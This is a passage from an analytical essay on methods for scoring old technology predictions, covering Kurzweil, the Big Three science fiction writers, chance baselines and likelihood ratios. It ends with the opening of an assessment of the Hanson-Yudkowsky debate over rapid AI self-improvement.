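
1. a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. a good prediction that had come true
3. something that might happen but had not yet
4. wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted an entry as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 entries met this standard, including about 80 per cent of those on computing and communication.

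The best-rated entries were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses of lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

Because success rates differ so much between fields, the overall figure depends on how many predictions come from each. If a quarter of the list had concerned computing and communication, only a third of the other predictions would have been judged correct. The 45 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for judging a forecast about medicine.

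Muehlhauser notes that averaging these ratings is technically wrong because the steps between them are not equal, though he guesses that this made little difference to the overall result. It could still change the result for a single entry. If four judges give a 1 and four give a 3, the average is 2 and the entry passes, although half the judges think it has not happened. If six give a 2 and two give a 3, the average is 2.25 and the entry fails, although six of the eight think it has happened. Asking the judges separately whether a prediction came true and how remarkable it was would avoid this.

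Kahn and Wiener indicated how confident they were, so their list allows a test that most old predictions do not. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation had a great likelihood of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree about 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Muehlhauser considered a mild reading, on which they gave 90 to 95 of the entries a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 per cent each. He preferred a harsher reading because the book next lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought every entry on the main list was likelier than those, they must have given each a probability above 83 per cent. Only 45 succeeded, so they were badly overconfident on this reading and still overconfident, though less so, on the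 mild one.

### How far the markers agree

Albright's judges differed greatly in how many predictions they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded ones, such as direct satellite broadcasts, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". If a study publishes only averages, readers can't see which predictions the judges disagreed on.

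In the 2020 test of Kurzweil's predictions, 34 volunteers each marked some or all of 105 statements on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), making 3,078 assessments. The organiser measured the spread of marks for each statement by its standard deviation, which is 0 if everyone gives the same mark, 1.4 if the marks fall evenly across the scale, and 2 if half the markers say true and half say false. The average was 0.97, a moderate level of agreement. All markers agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the statement that computation was everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

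Where markers choose between only two verdicts, a researcher can report how often they agree, but has to allow for agreement by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Suppose two markers each call 80 per cent of claims false. Even if they marked at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68 per cent of claims (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84 per cent, which sounds high, kappa is only (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

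Markers who agree can still all be wrong. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested two checks that would take little effort. One reader pointed out that volunteers might not know which technologies already existed, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many marks changed. Another suggested giving half the markers each statement and the other half its opposite. If 60 per cent accept "this technology is everywhere" and 55 per cent of the others accept "this technology is not everywhere", the total exceeds 100 per cent, so some people are agreeing with whatever they read.

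### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky asked Arb for this study and chose the three writers. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it online, and took the three names that came up. This made him less likely to favor writers whose predictions had come true, but the sample may still have been somewhat biased toward them. One reader suggested that science fiction becomes classic only decades after publication, and that writers whose futures soon look ridiculous may never reach that status. If so, the three had already been mildly selected for foresight.

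Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. As Karnofsky explained on his blog Cold Takes, the work took about eight weeks, with pattern-matching software and manual searches to find predictions and contractors to help score them. Arb also rated how hard each prediction had been:

1. already generally known
2. the consensus of experts
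3. speculative, but in line with a trend
4. ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

The raters knew how things had turned out, so hindsight may have biased their difficulty ratings. Arb combined these ratings with the marks in a score that gives a correct claim of difficulty 4 twice the credit of a correct claim of difficulty 2. The simpler measure is the share of technology claims that received full marks, regardless of difficulty. By that measure, Isaac Asimov was right 57 per cent of the time, Clarke 48 per cent and Heinlein 36 per cent.

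Arb left out fiction, but Clarke's book about 2019 contains imagined scenes. In one, a character, Halley Archer, starts "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, at age 92. Arb took this as a prediction that such therapy would exist and marked it false. It also inferred a prediction of flying cars from a passing comparison to teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers". Both readings are defensible, but a marker who counted only what Clarke asserted would have dropped both predictions, leaving him with two fewer misses.

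Arb offered $5 for each correction it accepted, and readers soon challenged some marks. One reader objected to the mark for Heinlein's 1949 prediction, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb had marked it wrong, although Sputnik went up eight years later and the first human twelve years later. The person who had collected the data explained that in context Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. The passage comes in a discussion of old people retiring to the Moon, where a frail Aunt Jane invites her relatives to visit. The reader looked up the text and conceded that the context changed the meaning considerably, although he thought Heinlein could still have argued for the literal reading.

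Another correction went in the other direction. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. When the same reader objected that Heinlein meant central control, Arb changed the mark to ambiguous, though the reader still called the prediction a miss.

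Reviewers have disagreed about how accurate Heinlein's predictions for 2000 were. In 1997 a critic named Rye went through them and found them laughably inaccurate. The novelist John C. Wright later went through them again in *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions* and judged them on the whole both bold and accurate.

If Asimov and Heinlein had each made around a hundred claims, a few disputed marks would not close the 21-percentage-point gap between them. The 9-point gap between Asimov and Clarke is less secure, because reversing five marks in each set could remove it.

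### Luu's review of professional futurists

In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu reached a far harsher conclusion about a different group, the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia whose predictions were old enough to check. He rated 7 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions accurate, 3 per cent of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10 per cent of the business writer Patrick Dixon's. He gave no comparable figure for most of the others. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were too vague, Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill had mostly made predictions for dates still to come, and Luu found only a few predictions by Buckminster Fuller, none of them accurate.

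Luu says that every futurist in this group had a poor record. To find out what works, he added people he remembered as having done better, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 per cent, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100. He concluded that accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while inaccurate ones applied a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. This explanation is plausible, and Luu notes that it resembles what Philip Tetlock found with very different data. But the comparison is weak evidence for it, since Luu took the first group from a list and chose the second because he already believed its members had done well. He acknowledges that this may bias the result.

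The two reviews differ too much for Luu's 3 to 10 per cent and Arb's 36 to 57 per cent to show that novelists predict better than futurists. Arb searched a large body of work and split sentences finely, so modest remarks about office computers counted alongside Moon colonies. Luu marked predictions for which professional futurists had become known, and those are probably bolder on average. He was also wary of "rounding up", his term for reading the facts generously until they fit a favoured conclusion, and he accuses both futurists and some longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) of doing it. A marker can also round up, for example by accepting an autopilot as close enough to a predicted electronic brain.

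Luu's own judgements also show that marking claims one by one can miss a forecaster's strengths. He thought Dixon, who scored 10 per cent, was much better on the big picture than any other futurist he reviewed. He admired the "uncanny accuracy" with which Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft ranked the importance of technologies, but their timing was too vague to score.

### One forecaster, many scores

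Kurzweil's predictions best show how much the marking matters, because several groups have marked them. The 86 per cent comes from a claim that he had made 147 predictions since the 1990s, of which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", or out by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure would be 78 per cent. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim and cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. Luu retrieved the list as it stood when Diamandis wrote, marked it himself, and got 7 per cent.

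Armstrong's results fall between these figures. He sent each of his nine volunteers the 172 statements for 2009 in a different random order. They made 531 assessments. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, marked almost the same statements under nearly the same instructions, but its members chose which ones to mark. For the 2020 test, Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

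| Marker | Predictions | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own claim | 147 since the 1990s | Correct, or out by a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | True or weakly true by 2011 | 30% |
| The 2020 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | True or weakly true in 2019 | 24% |
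| Luu | The Wikipedia list | Luu's own judgement | 7% |

The rows cover different sets of predictions, so marking rules cannot explain the whole range. The two groups that marked the 2009 statements come closest to a fair comparison, and their results differ by 12 points. The result from the first group, Armstrong's volunteers, varies by more than that depending on how the success rate is calculated. They marked 146 statements true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false and 172 false, and could not decide on 58. Excluding the undecided cases raises the success rate from 42 to 48 per cent. Counting only statements marked "true" as successes then lowers it to 31 per cent.

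The drop from 42 per cent for 2009 to 24 per cent for 2019 fits the view that longer forecasts are harder. The second test also used different volunteers and had no grace period, so some of the drop may come from these changes in method.

Two people can read one of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and reach opposite verdicts on it. He wrote that cables would be disappearing and that parts of a computer, such as pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and keyboards, would communicate using short-distance wireless technology.

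| Rule | Question for the marker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Had wireless parts become more common by 2011? | True |
| Strict | Did all five kinds of part normally work without a cable? | False |
| Split into five | Which of the five normally worked without a cable? | Microphones only, so 1 out of 5 |

In his earlier test, Armstrong marked Kurzweil's prediction about wireless components weakly true, though he noted the tangle of cables on his own desk. One reader called it false because wired mice, displays and printers were more common than wireless ones. Another counted one of the five named components as correct, and others doubted even the microphones. "False" fits the text better, because Kurzweil chose to name the components. A rule that ignores such details would reward predictors for adding them to sound precise.

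That earlier test covered ten predictions drawn at random, and Armstrong found five of them true to some extent. One reader gave Kurzweil 4 out of 10 and thought that generous. Another, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, put the score at 10 to 20 per cent. Armstrong replied that he had thought he was being too strict.

When a prediction has a number and a deadline, strict and lenient markers have little to disagree about, and some of these predictions fail under any reasonable rule. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He put the current gain at almost half a year. Luu gives the actual gain as about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it had not been speeding up. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the same milestone by 2029, so the date had slipped 18 years in 15 years.

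### Reading a hit rate without a baseline

A hit rate can show that people were overconfident, provided they said how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent suggests overconfidence, however hard the predictions were, because they seem to have expected more than 83 per cent. A hit rate can also warn readers against taking a predictor's statements at face value. According to both groups of volunteers, someone who planned in 1999 on all of Kurzweil's statements for 2009 coming true would have been wrong at least as often as right.

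Marking predictions one by one cannot show whether the predictor had any insight. Armstrong told his volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would have counted in full. He nevertheless concluded that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, since the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, the reply was that this was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to yield a base rate. Albright's result has the same problem. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought each innovation was, so we can't tell whether predicting "pervasive business use of computers" took foresight or only repeated what people in the industry already expected.

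Caplan has the only perfect score in Luu's review, which Luu attributes to making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. A ranking by hit rate would put Caplan far above Asimov, who got about 40% of his predictions wrong but was trying to describe the world fifty years ahead.

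## What counts as chance

Even a hit rate below 50 per cent may be better than chance. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, part of a textbook on technology forecasting, gives success rates that range from 18 per cent for 22 forecasts about housing to 78 per cent for 18 forecasts about new materials. The median field's rate was 45 per cent, which the textbook describes as "much better than chance". Chance here must mean something other than a coin toss, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. Researchers have at least five baselines to choose from, and the same record may be better than chance on one baseline but not on another.

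### Equal odds, no change, base rates and lay opinion

The simplest baseline gives every possible answer the same probability. Muehlhauser calls a random guesser a "dart-throwing chimp". This baseline suits Philip Tetlock's questions, which had fixed sets of mutually exclusive answers that covered every possibility. For example, a state's borders could stay the same, expand or contract. But borders seldom move, so anyone who always answered "the same" would easily beat random guessing.

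The status quo rule, which always predicts no change, can be hard to beat. The International Institute of Forecasters reports that few entrants in VN1, a 2024 forecasting competition, did better than a model that predicted no change. The rule usually becomes less accurate over several decades, because more things have time to change.

A base rate turns the frequency of past events into a probability. If a kind of event happens in one year out of twenty on average, the chance of at least one is about 23 per cent over five years and 79 per cent over thirty. For lists of promising inventions, a researcher could start from Funk's finding that 4 of the 40 technologies in *Technology Review* became large. A base-rate rule would then give each entry on a similar new list a 10 per cent chance of becoming large, while the status quo rule would give it none.

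Both rules give every entry less than a 50 per cent chance of success, so they have the same hit rate. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, can distinguish them. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If one in ten of the new entries succeeds, the base-rate rule scores 0.09 and the status quo rule 0.10. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The weakness of a base rate is that it depends on a reference class, which either side in a dispute may reject.

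Muehlhauser also suggests a simple poll of broadly educated people, taken when the forecasters made their predictions. This baseline comes closest to measuring what expertise adds. But such polls seldom exist, and nobody can conduct one afterwards among people who don't know what happened. A researcher may have to use newspaper editorials instead, which show what editors thought worth printing and not necessarily what their readers believed.

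### Extending a trend

A researcher can assume that a technology's recorded trend in cost or performance will continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this assumption on the histories of 53 technologies. They used a general version of Moore's law, which originally described the growing number of components on a computer chip. In the general version, each technology's cost falls exponentially at its own rate. Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant average amount plus a random amount, and that part of each random change carries over into the next year.

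The model was tested by hindcasting, which means fitting the trend to the data up to a past date and comparing the resulting forecast with the later data. After rescaling, the forecast errors for different technologies and horizons followed a single distribution. A researcher can therefore forecast a cost from its trend and estimate how far the actual cost is likely to differ from that forecast.

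If none of the random change carries over, the expected error has a simple formula:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of the yearly random change in the logarithm, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term adds up the random changes still to come. The τ²/m term reflects the error in the estimated trend, whose effect on the forecast grows with each further year. With only five past changes, the typical error of a forecast 20 years ahead is about nine times that of a forecast one year ahead.

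A model like this can show how bold a claim was. Suppose the cost of a device has fallen by about 10 per cent a year for 20 years, with K equal to 0.1, and a writer predicts that it will at least halve in the next ten. If the trend continues, the cost will fall to 35 per cent of its present level, and the formula gives the prediction roughly an 80 per cent chance of being right. An enthusiast who gets this right has done little more than extend the trend, while a sceptic who correctly rejects the prediction was right against odds of about four to one.

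Under Wright's law, a rival rule, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a study concluding that Wright's law gives the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind". In later hindcasts, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two rules usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Moore's law is therefore good enough for a baseline, and it is simpler to use because it does not require a forecast of future production.

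CSET, a research centre for security and emerging technology, used projections from past data in this way to test whether a crowd of forecasters had foreseen departures from the trend on 16 questions. Early results suggested that crowds might be able to do so. This is a harder test than asking whether the forecasts were right, because forecasters get no credit for repeating the trend. But many debates about transformative technologies begin before there is any trend to extend, as in 1901, when there was no data on the cost of aeroplanes.

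### Why "by 2000" does not mean 50 per cent

If every possible outcome is given equal odds, the probability of a claim depends on how the outcomes are listed. With only two outcomes, a mine or no mine, the claim "there will be a mine on the Moon by 2000" has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the outcomes are an American mine, a Soviet mine, a mine run by someone else and no mine, three of the four make the claim true, so its chance rises to 75 per cent.

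The chance that a prediction comes true also depends on its deadline. An event that happens in one year out of twenty is unlikely within five years but likely within thirty, even though the only possible answers in both cases are "yes" and "no". Adding detail can lower the chance but never raise it, since a lunar mine with a thousand workers cannot be more likely than a lunar mine of any size.

Most bold and specific claims about inventions are probably false, so a coin flip is the wrong baseline for them. The 3 per cent accuracy that Luu found for Michio Kaku is therefore less surprising than it would be if half of such claims came true. Anyone who denied all of Kaku's predictions would have been right almost every time, but this would probably have taken no skill. For the same reason, Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent does not mean that they did worse than chance.

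### Three studies that used a random guess

The Tauri Group, a US consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology, tried to work out how often claims that gave a date would come true by chance. Its researchers did three studies of old forecasts.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes affected the accuracy of about 300 forecasts. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts' forecasts were the most accurate about whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were the most accurate about when.

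Carie Mullins extended this work in a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense. According to a summary by the website New Space Economy, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods were more accurate than a random guess, and short-term forecasts again did better than longer-term ones.

The third study is the one Muehlhauser commissioned. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The team could check 435 of them, set aside the 12 with the largest errors, all failures, and tested the remaining 423.

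Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened close enough to the predicted date. The margin on either side was 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened from 1997 to 2003. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range.

1. The longest forecast looked 36 years ahead, and the largest remaining error was 23 years. Mullins added these and assumed that each event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period.
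2. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window for success, so a guess would be right with probability 7/59, or 12 per cent.
3. The window grows with the length of the forecast. The same calculation gives 3 per cent for a one-year forecast and 38 per cent for a 36-year forecast.
4. Averaging over all lengths from 1 to 36 years gives 21 per cent.

Mullins acknowledges that the 30 per cent tolerance was a subjective choice. A 10 per cent tolerance would lower the chance rate to 8 per cent, and a 50 per cent tolerance would raise it to 33 per cent.

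| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple methods | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 58 | 17% |
| Source analysis | 1 of 8 | 13% |

Mullins concluded that all seven methods were more accurate than a guess, but the test does not show this. It was a test of whether any method had scored so far below 21 per cent that bad luck could not explain it. None had, but that does not make them all better than a guess, and expert sourcing scored below 21 per cent. When the methods are tested for scores significantly above 21 per cent, the top five in the table pass, but expert sourcing and source analysis do not. One of those five is multiple methods, and all seven of its forecasts came from one document.

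### How fragile the 21 per cent is

Small changes to the chance rate can change these verdicts. In an appendix, Mullins repeats the test on all 435 forecasts. The experts succeeded in 9 out of 61, and Mullins gives a probability of 0.04, low enough to call them worse than a guess. With a chance rate of 21 per cent, however, a guesser would score 9 or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. A probability of 0.04 fits a chance rate of about 25 per cent, which is what Mullins's formula gives for forecasts of 10 to 36 years, the only lengths in the study. The 21 per cent rate also averages in forecasts of one to nine years, which the study excluded.

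The 59-year period is just as open to question. Mullins calculated it after removing the 12 largest errors, and in five of those cases, by Mullins's dating, the event had happened before the forecast. Keeping the largest error, 42 years, would have made the period 78 years and the chance rate about 16 per cent. The dating is also sometimes doubtful. One 1964 forecast was that the military would have a light rocket-type weapon by 1984. The researchers noted that the bazooka had existed since 1942 and suspected that they were misreading the forecast.

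The chance rate also depends on the time horizon, because longer forecasts had wider windows and guesses would have succeeded more often. Mullins found similar success rates at all horizons and concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another, but this comparison leaves out the difference in chance rates. The last column below gives a separate chance rate for each group, calculated with Mullins's formula and assuming that the forecasts were spread evenly over the lengths in the group.

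| Length of forecast | Successes | Success rate | Chance rate for that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 124 | 34% | 17% |
| 21–36 years | 94 of 252 | 37% | 31% |

On these figures, the forecasters' lead over guessing shrinks from 22 percentage points to 6. Their success rate held steady because the range of dates counted as correct widened with the length of the forecast, to almost 23 years for the longest ones.

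Another correction favours the forecasters. Mullins's guess assumes that every event happens within the 59 years, but only 236 of the 423 forecasts have a recorded date for the event. Randomly chosen dates would be wrong for all the others, so the overall chance rate would fall from 21 to about 12 per cent. Comparing experts with random dates also measures only how well they predict when something will happen, and Fye and colleagues found them strongest at predicting whether it will.

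Two seemingly contradictory results from the earlier studies can both be true, because one groups forecasts by horizon and the other by method. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper about the far future, quotes Fye and colleagues in a note as finding evidence that "long-term forecasts have a worse success rate than a random guess". In the 2012 report, six of the eight methods beat a random guess. Suppose a method produced 60 short-term forecasts, 30 of them right, and 40 long-term forecasts, 6 of them right. It would score 36 per cent overall and beat a random guess with a 21 per cent success rate, but its long-term forecasts would score only 15 per cent.

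The data also differ. According to Mullins, the article by Fye and colleagues came out of the first study, while the result for six methods comes from the larger 2012 sample. The statistical test may also have contributed to the difference, since Mullins says the 2018 tests date from the earlier studies. If the 2012 report used the same test, some of its six methods may simply not have been significantly worse than a guess.

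The 2018 result for long-term forecasts, 36 per cent correct overall, looks much better than the earlier one. It is weak evidence that long-range forecasting works, because Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents partly for their analytical rigour and many of the forecasts concerned populations, which change slowly. The accuracy of Tetlock's experts also declined towards chance at longer horizons but stayed above it. His chance rate is easier to defend because he wrote the possible answers himself.

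Muehlhauser says in a note that he does not find the null models of Fye and colleagues or Mullins convincing. The only reason he gives is that long-range questions rarely allow a convincing null model. The figures support him, since reasonable changes to Mullins's assumptions move the chance rate anywhere from about 12 to 25 per cent. At the top of that range, the experts would have done significantly worse than chance. Comparisons between methods are more useful, because every method was scored by the same definition of success. Quantitative trend analysis beat expert sourcing by 32 percentage points, and that gap does not depend on the chance rate.

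### One side of every debate is right

On yes-or-no questions, chance is 50 per cent, but that figure can mislead when a researcher scores both sides of a debate. If one person says that a technology will arrive by 2000 and another says that it won't, one of them must be right. Scoring both sides of 100 such debates will therefore always give 100 correct answers out of 200, however skilled the debaters were.

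The average can move away from 50 per cent for reasons that have little to do with foresight. If three enthusiasts argue with one sceptic and the technology fails, the four debaters have a hit rate of 25 per cent. If one side predicts 1980 and the other 1990, and the technology arrives in 2010, both are wrong and the hit rate is zero.

A useful test is whether someone could have picked the winning side beforehand. The researcher chooses a feature that people could observe at the time, such as specialist training, belonging to the majority, or arguing from an explicit model, and counts how often the side with that feature was right. The count for specialists excludes debates that had specialists on both sides, because those debates can't show whether specialists are more often right. A coin flip is a fair baseline because it picks the winning side half the time, however hard the question.

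Specialists should also be compared with baselines other than the coin. Suppose that they took one side in each of 60 debates and were right in 45 of them, or 75 per cent. A coin would almost never do so well. But if the sceptics were right in 42 of the 60, someone who always backed the sceptics would have scored 70 per cent. The specialists can improve on that rule only in debates where they sided with the enthusiasts. If there were 15 of these, and the specialists were right in 9 and wrong in 6, they beat the rule by only three debates. A coin would get at least 9 of the 15 right about 30 per cent of the time.

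The researcher should choose the features before looking at the results. If none of 20 features is related to accuracy, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5 per cent level is 64 per cent.

Another test is how often neutral readers of the time picked the winning side. A neutral reader is someone who read both sides before the outcome and had no stake in either, such as a reviewer or a member of an official inquiry. If these readers were right clearly more than half the time, the published arguments contained useful information, even if the researcher cannot identify which feature of the arguments was informative. If they did no better than chance, a good argument on one side of a present-day dispute is weaker evidence than it seems. Such readers are rare, because they must have recorded a verdict at the time to rule out hindsight bias.

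### How many claims are enough

Suppose specialists were right about 13 of 20 yes-or-no claims, or 65 per cent. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right with probability 0.13, so luck is still a reasonable explanation. If 14 of the 20 events did not happen, the status quo rule would have got 14 right, one more than the specialists. The specialists may still have been more useful than the rule, which misses all six events that did happen, but we can't tell from their hit rate alone.

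A larger sample is needed to tell skill from luck. Suppose that specialists are really right 60 per cent of the time. A researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of declaring skill where there is none. The number of independent claims required is about

n = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 153

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The required sample depends heavily on how skilled the group is. The researcher would need 37 claims if the specialists were right 70 per cent of the time, but about 617 if they were right 55 per cent of the time.

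The formula assumes that each claim is a separate piece of evidence, but one debater's claims often share the same assumptions. Events can link claims too, as with the five metals whose prices the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on, since one recession can lower all five. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (claims per debate − 1) × correlation within a debate

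Suppose each debate supplies five claims and the correlation is 0.3. If success and failure are equally likely overall, someone who is right about one claim has a 65 per cent chance of being right about another from the same debate. The multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so the researcher needs about 337 claims from 68 debates. A study with 60 debates and 300 claims would be slightly too small.

Taking more claims from each debate doesn't help much. With 20 claims per debate, the researcher would still need 52 debates and about 1,025 claims. At this correlation, any study would need at least about 46 debates, however many claims it took from each. A researcher with limited time should therefore look for new debates before extracting more claims from those already in the sample. Results from debates about related technologies may also be correlated, in which case even 68 debates would be too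 few.

The same correction weakens the comparison between experts and other forecasters in Mullins's study. Nearly all of the 58 expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND report. If the correlation among them was only 0.05, they carried about as much information as 15 independent forecasts, and if it was 0.3, about as much as three. The experts' 17 per cent may therefore reflect the faults of that report more than any general weakness of expert opinion.

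## Scoring two sides of a debate against each other

One way to compare the two sides of a debate is to ask which debater would have been more surprised by what happened. This gives neither side credit for predictions that both made, such as faster computers.

### Measuring surprise

Suppose an enthusiast gives an invention an 80 per cent chance of reaching the market within ten years, a sceptic gives it 30 per cent, and it does reach the market. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one side gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other side gave to it. Here it is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, in the enthusiast's favour. Taking the logarithm to base 2 converts the ratio into bits:

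score in bits = log₂(0.8 / 0.3) ≈ 1.4

A side earns one bit if it gave the outcome twice the probability that its opponent did, and two bits if it gave four times the probability. If an enthusiast gave an invention an 80% chance of arriving, a sceptic gave it 30%, and it arrived, the enthusiast earns log₂(0.8 / 0.3), or 1.4 bits. A reader who had trusted both equally would now put the odds at 8 to 3 that the enthusiast is the better guide. If the invention had not arrived, the sceptic would have earned log₂(0.7 / 0.2), or 1.8 bits. A scorer can add up the bits from several claims if the claims are independent.

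The score only measures how well one side did relative to the other. If one side gave an event 2 per cent and the other 1 per cent, and it happened, the first side gains one bit even though both had practically ruled it out. A researcher can guard against this by also scoring each side against a simple baseline, such as a base rate. One confident mistake can also decide the total. Someone who gave 1 per cent to an event that happened loses 5.6 bits to someone who gave it 50 per cent, enough to cancel four wins of 1.4 bits each.

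Most debaters never state a probability, so the scorer has to infer one from their words. For example, the enthusiast might write only that the invention will "probably" arrive, and the sceptic might write "I doubt it".

| Reading of the words | "Probably" | "I doubt it" | Enthusiast's score if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 bits |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 bits |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.1 | 3.2 bits |

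All three readings are reasonable, but the strong one gives more than five times as many bits as the mild one. With several claims, the choice of reading can change the winner, because a scorer may read one debater's doubts strongly and the other's mildly. It is safest to report the total under both a mild and a strong reading.

### The debate over rapid self-improvement

The best-known attempt to score a technology debate in this way concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges.

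Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself would probably make a sudden leap, which he called "FOOM". Within weeks or hours, that one system would become far smarter than anything else and could produce technologies that would take humans decades to develop. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very fast, but he thought many systems, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together, with no single system getting far ahead.

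Nobody could test the central claim in 2023, but the two men had also made many smaller predictions. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author 1a3orn (2023) scored those on which strong evidence had since appeared. To limit cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only the roughly 700-page book and mostly chose predictions affirmed there more than once. Using one debate also let 1a3orn compare the two men, by asking whether later events would have surprised a believer in one man's view much more than a believer in the other's. 1a3orn assigned no probabilities, so the results are likelihood ratios expressed only in words.

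Five of the predictions seemed fairly easy to call:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Cyc project a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before brain emulation? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
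| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Cyc is a database of facts about the world that people enter by hand in logical form, so that a program can reason from them. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought it didn't capture anything about the real world, because it only connected words to other words. In 2011, Hanson partly retreated from his view, acknowledging that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind. Language models have since far outperformed Cyc without using its database.

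Brain emulation means scanning a human brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer. Hanson thought this slightly more likely to come first than AI written by programmers. 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a little credit here, because both men were very unsure about dates. If Hanson gave AI a 45 per cent chance of coming first, Yudkowsky would have earned only log₂(1 / 0.45), or about 1.2 bits, even if he had been certain that AI would come first.

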